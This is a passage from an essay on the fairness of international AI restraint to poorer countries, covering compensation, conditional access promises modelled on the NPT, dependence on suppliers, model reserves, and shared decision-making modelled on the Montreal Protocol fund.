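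People can wrong others by preventing something from existing. If a government banned malaria vaccine research out of spite, it would wrong the children a vaccine would have saved. Those children would have a claim against unjustified interference, which is different from a claim to the vaccine. AI restraint is also interference, but it has a serious purpose. Preventing the next model wrongs nobody if the danger is large enough, but people in poorer countries have a valid complaint if the danger is small or the limit is far too strict.

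A justified limit may still call for some compensation. When officials kill healthy chickens to stop bird flu, many governments pay the farmer for the birds, even though the farmer had no right to spread the disease. They are much less willing to pay for the eggs the birds would have laid. By this analogy, a poorer country has a strong claim if restraint takes away a service its hospitals already use, and a weaker one if it loses a future model whose benefits nobody can measure.

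States have nonetheless made promises about future technology. In the 1960s, some engineers expected to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required countries without nuclear weapons to give up making such explosives, so Article V promised them any peaceful benefits at a price that excluded research and development costs. Peaceful explosions never became a useful service, and Article V went unused. The arrangement is still a close precedent for an AI treaty because it paired a ban on building the technology with a claim to whatever the permitted builders might produce.

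Poorer countries have a reason to ask for such a clause early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that some agreements, such as those to share power once AI has become much more capable, are feasible only beforehand. Nobody knows for certain which company or country will lead when a cap ends, so each has some interest in a promise that would protect it if it fell behind. Once one of them has won, it has much less reason to agree. The promise could be conditional, so that members would get access to new models on stated terms if the parties ever raised or lifted the cap, and the leaders would not have to share anything under it if they never did.

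### Who should pay for safety

Restraint would protect people in Malawi from a catastrophe as much as it would protect people in California. About four-fifths of the world's population lives in poorer countries, so most of the lives saved by avoiding a global catastrophe would be there. One could argue that these countries should therefore bear part of the burden of restraint, or at least not ask for compensation.

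The gain in safety could easily exceed the loss. A person with an income of $2,000 might lose $75 because of a two-year delay. If they value their life at a hundred years' income, or $200,000, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers their risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by more than about 1 in 2,700. Many advocates of restraint think the risk is far larger than that. This calculation leaves out people who would die because better medicine arrived late, and the result would be quite different for a permanent ban. Still, a poorer country can't claim the value of the AI it would miss as a net loss without subtracting the gain in safety.

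A country doesn't owe money just because AI restraint makes it safer. If a neighbour stores explosives next to your house and then agrees to remove them, you gain safety but don't owe a share of the removal costs. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh list imposing risk among further arguments for sharing AI's benefits, since developers may owe something to the people they expose to danger. The climate argument's principle of ability to pay still applies here, and it also favours poorer countries.

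This reply works best against countries whose companies create the danger. It gives Malawi no special claim on Portugal, which has no frontier developer either, although Portugal is better able to pay. It also doesn't excuse China, which is both a developing country and a source of the risk. It is fair to expect every country to comply. A poorer country can report its large computing clusters and refuse to host forbidden training, as long as others pay for any expensive inspections. If it accepts those duties, it has a fair claim to some of what the cooperation produces, even if the treaty would have made it better off without any payment.

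### Dependence on suppliers

Supplying a country with AI can restore its access but still leave it at the supplier's mercy. Some philosophers, including Philip Pettit, hold that being subject to another's unchecked power is itself a wrong, even if that power is never used. On this view, a hospital that depends on a foreign model has a complaint even while the model is working well.

Benefit-sharing could make the problem worse. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states may use it to press weaker ones into policies against their interests. They also note that governments could encourage countries to join an agreement by tying access to compliance with safety rules. Those governments could later use the threat of cutting off access to win a UN vote or a mining concession.

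The South Centre wants technical support to come without restrictive conditions on how countries use it. That is reasonable for a small tool that screens for tuberculosis, but a safety regime exists to impose some conditions on a model that can break into computer systems. It would be fairer to demand that the conditions be the same for every country, known in advance and limited to safety. A body that the suppliers do not control should decide whether a user has broken them.

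A reserve like the one for nuclear fuel could be a partial remedy. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries that cannot get fuel through the normal market, for example because of a political dispute. Donors paid about $150 million to set it up. A similar reserve for AI could hold copies of permitted models and enough chips to run them for hospitals and schools that had lost their supplier.

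A country that built its own model would still depend on foreign chips, and even American companies rely on a Dutch firm's machines for the best ones. Countries also depend on foreign aircraft without usually feeling dominated by the manufacturers, partly because they can choose between suppliers and hold them to contracts. Dependence is objectionable mainly because the supplier is free to cut off a customer who has nowhere else to go. Contracts, reserves and competing suppliers can reduce that power, but they can't replace the skills people would have gained by building AI themselves. A country that values those skills therefore has a further reason to ask for shared computing.

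### A voice in the rules

A country could receive free models and generous payments and still have a complaint if others had decided everything for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat a say in governing a technology as a separate claim from a share of its benefits. The case for a say is that the rules, and the dangers behind them, affect people everywhere. A country's people could be killed if a limit is too loose or denied a cure if it is too strict. This case holds whether the country would mainly lose production or access, and even if it would lose nothing.

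Few poorer countries now have much say in international AI governance. UNCTAD reports that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, are party to none of seven major international AI initiatives. Effoduh and colleagues include a say in standards among their four tests of a fair distribution, alongside who benefits, who bears the burdens and who gains the capacity to use AI. A seat is of little use to a ministry that can't send an expert to fill it, so *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) recommends working groups on how standards suit places with poor connectivity, mentoring for new policymakers, and money for joint research.

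The Montreal Protocol's fund gives developing countries a real share of power. Its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from the rest. If the members can't agree, large decisions need a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group, so the donors cannot outvote the recipients. An AI agreement could use such a committee to decide how to spend a fund, which narrow uses to exempt and what access members should get.

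The level of the cap is harder to settle. If every country had a veto, one government could block a limit that the rest of the world needed, and negotiations among nearly 200 states can be slow, as the pandemic talks were. In an emergency, the countries able to build frontier AI might reasonably act first. They could set a limit that expires after two or three years unless a wider body renews it, and poorer countries could hold enough votes in that body to demand changes. That would give the great powers a reason to take those countries' demands for access seriously before the limit expired.
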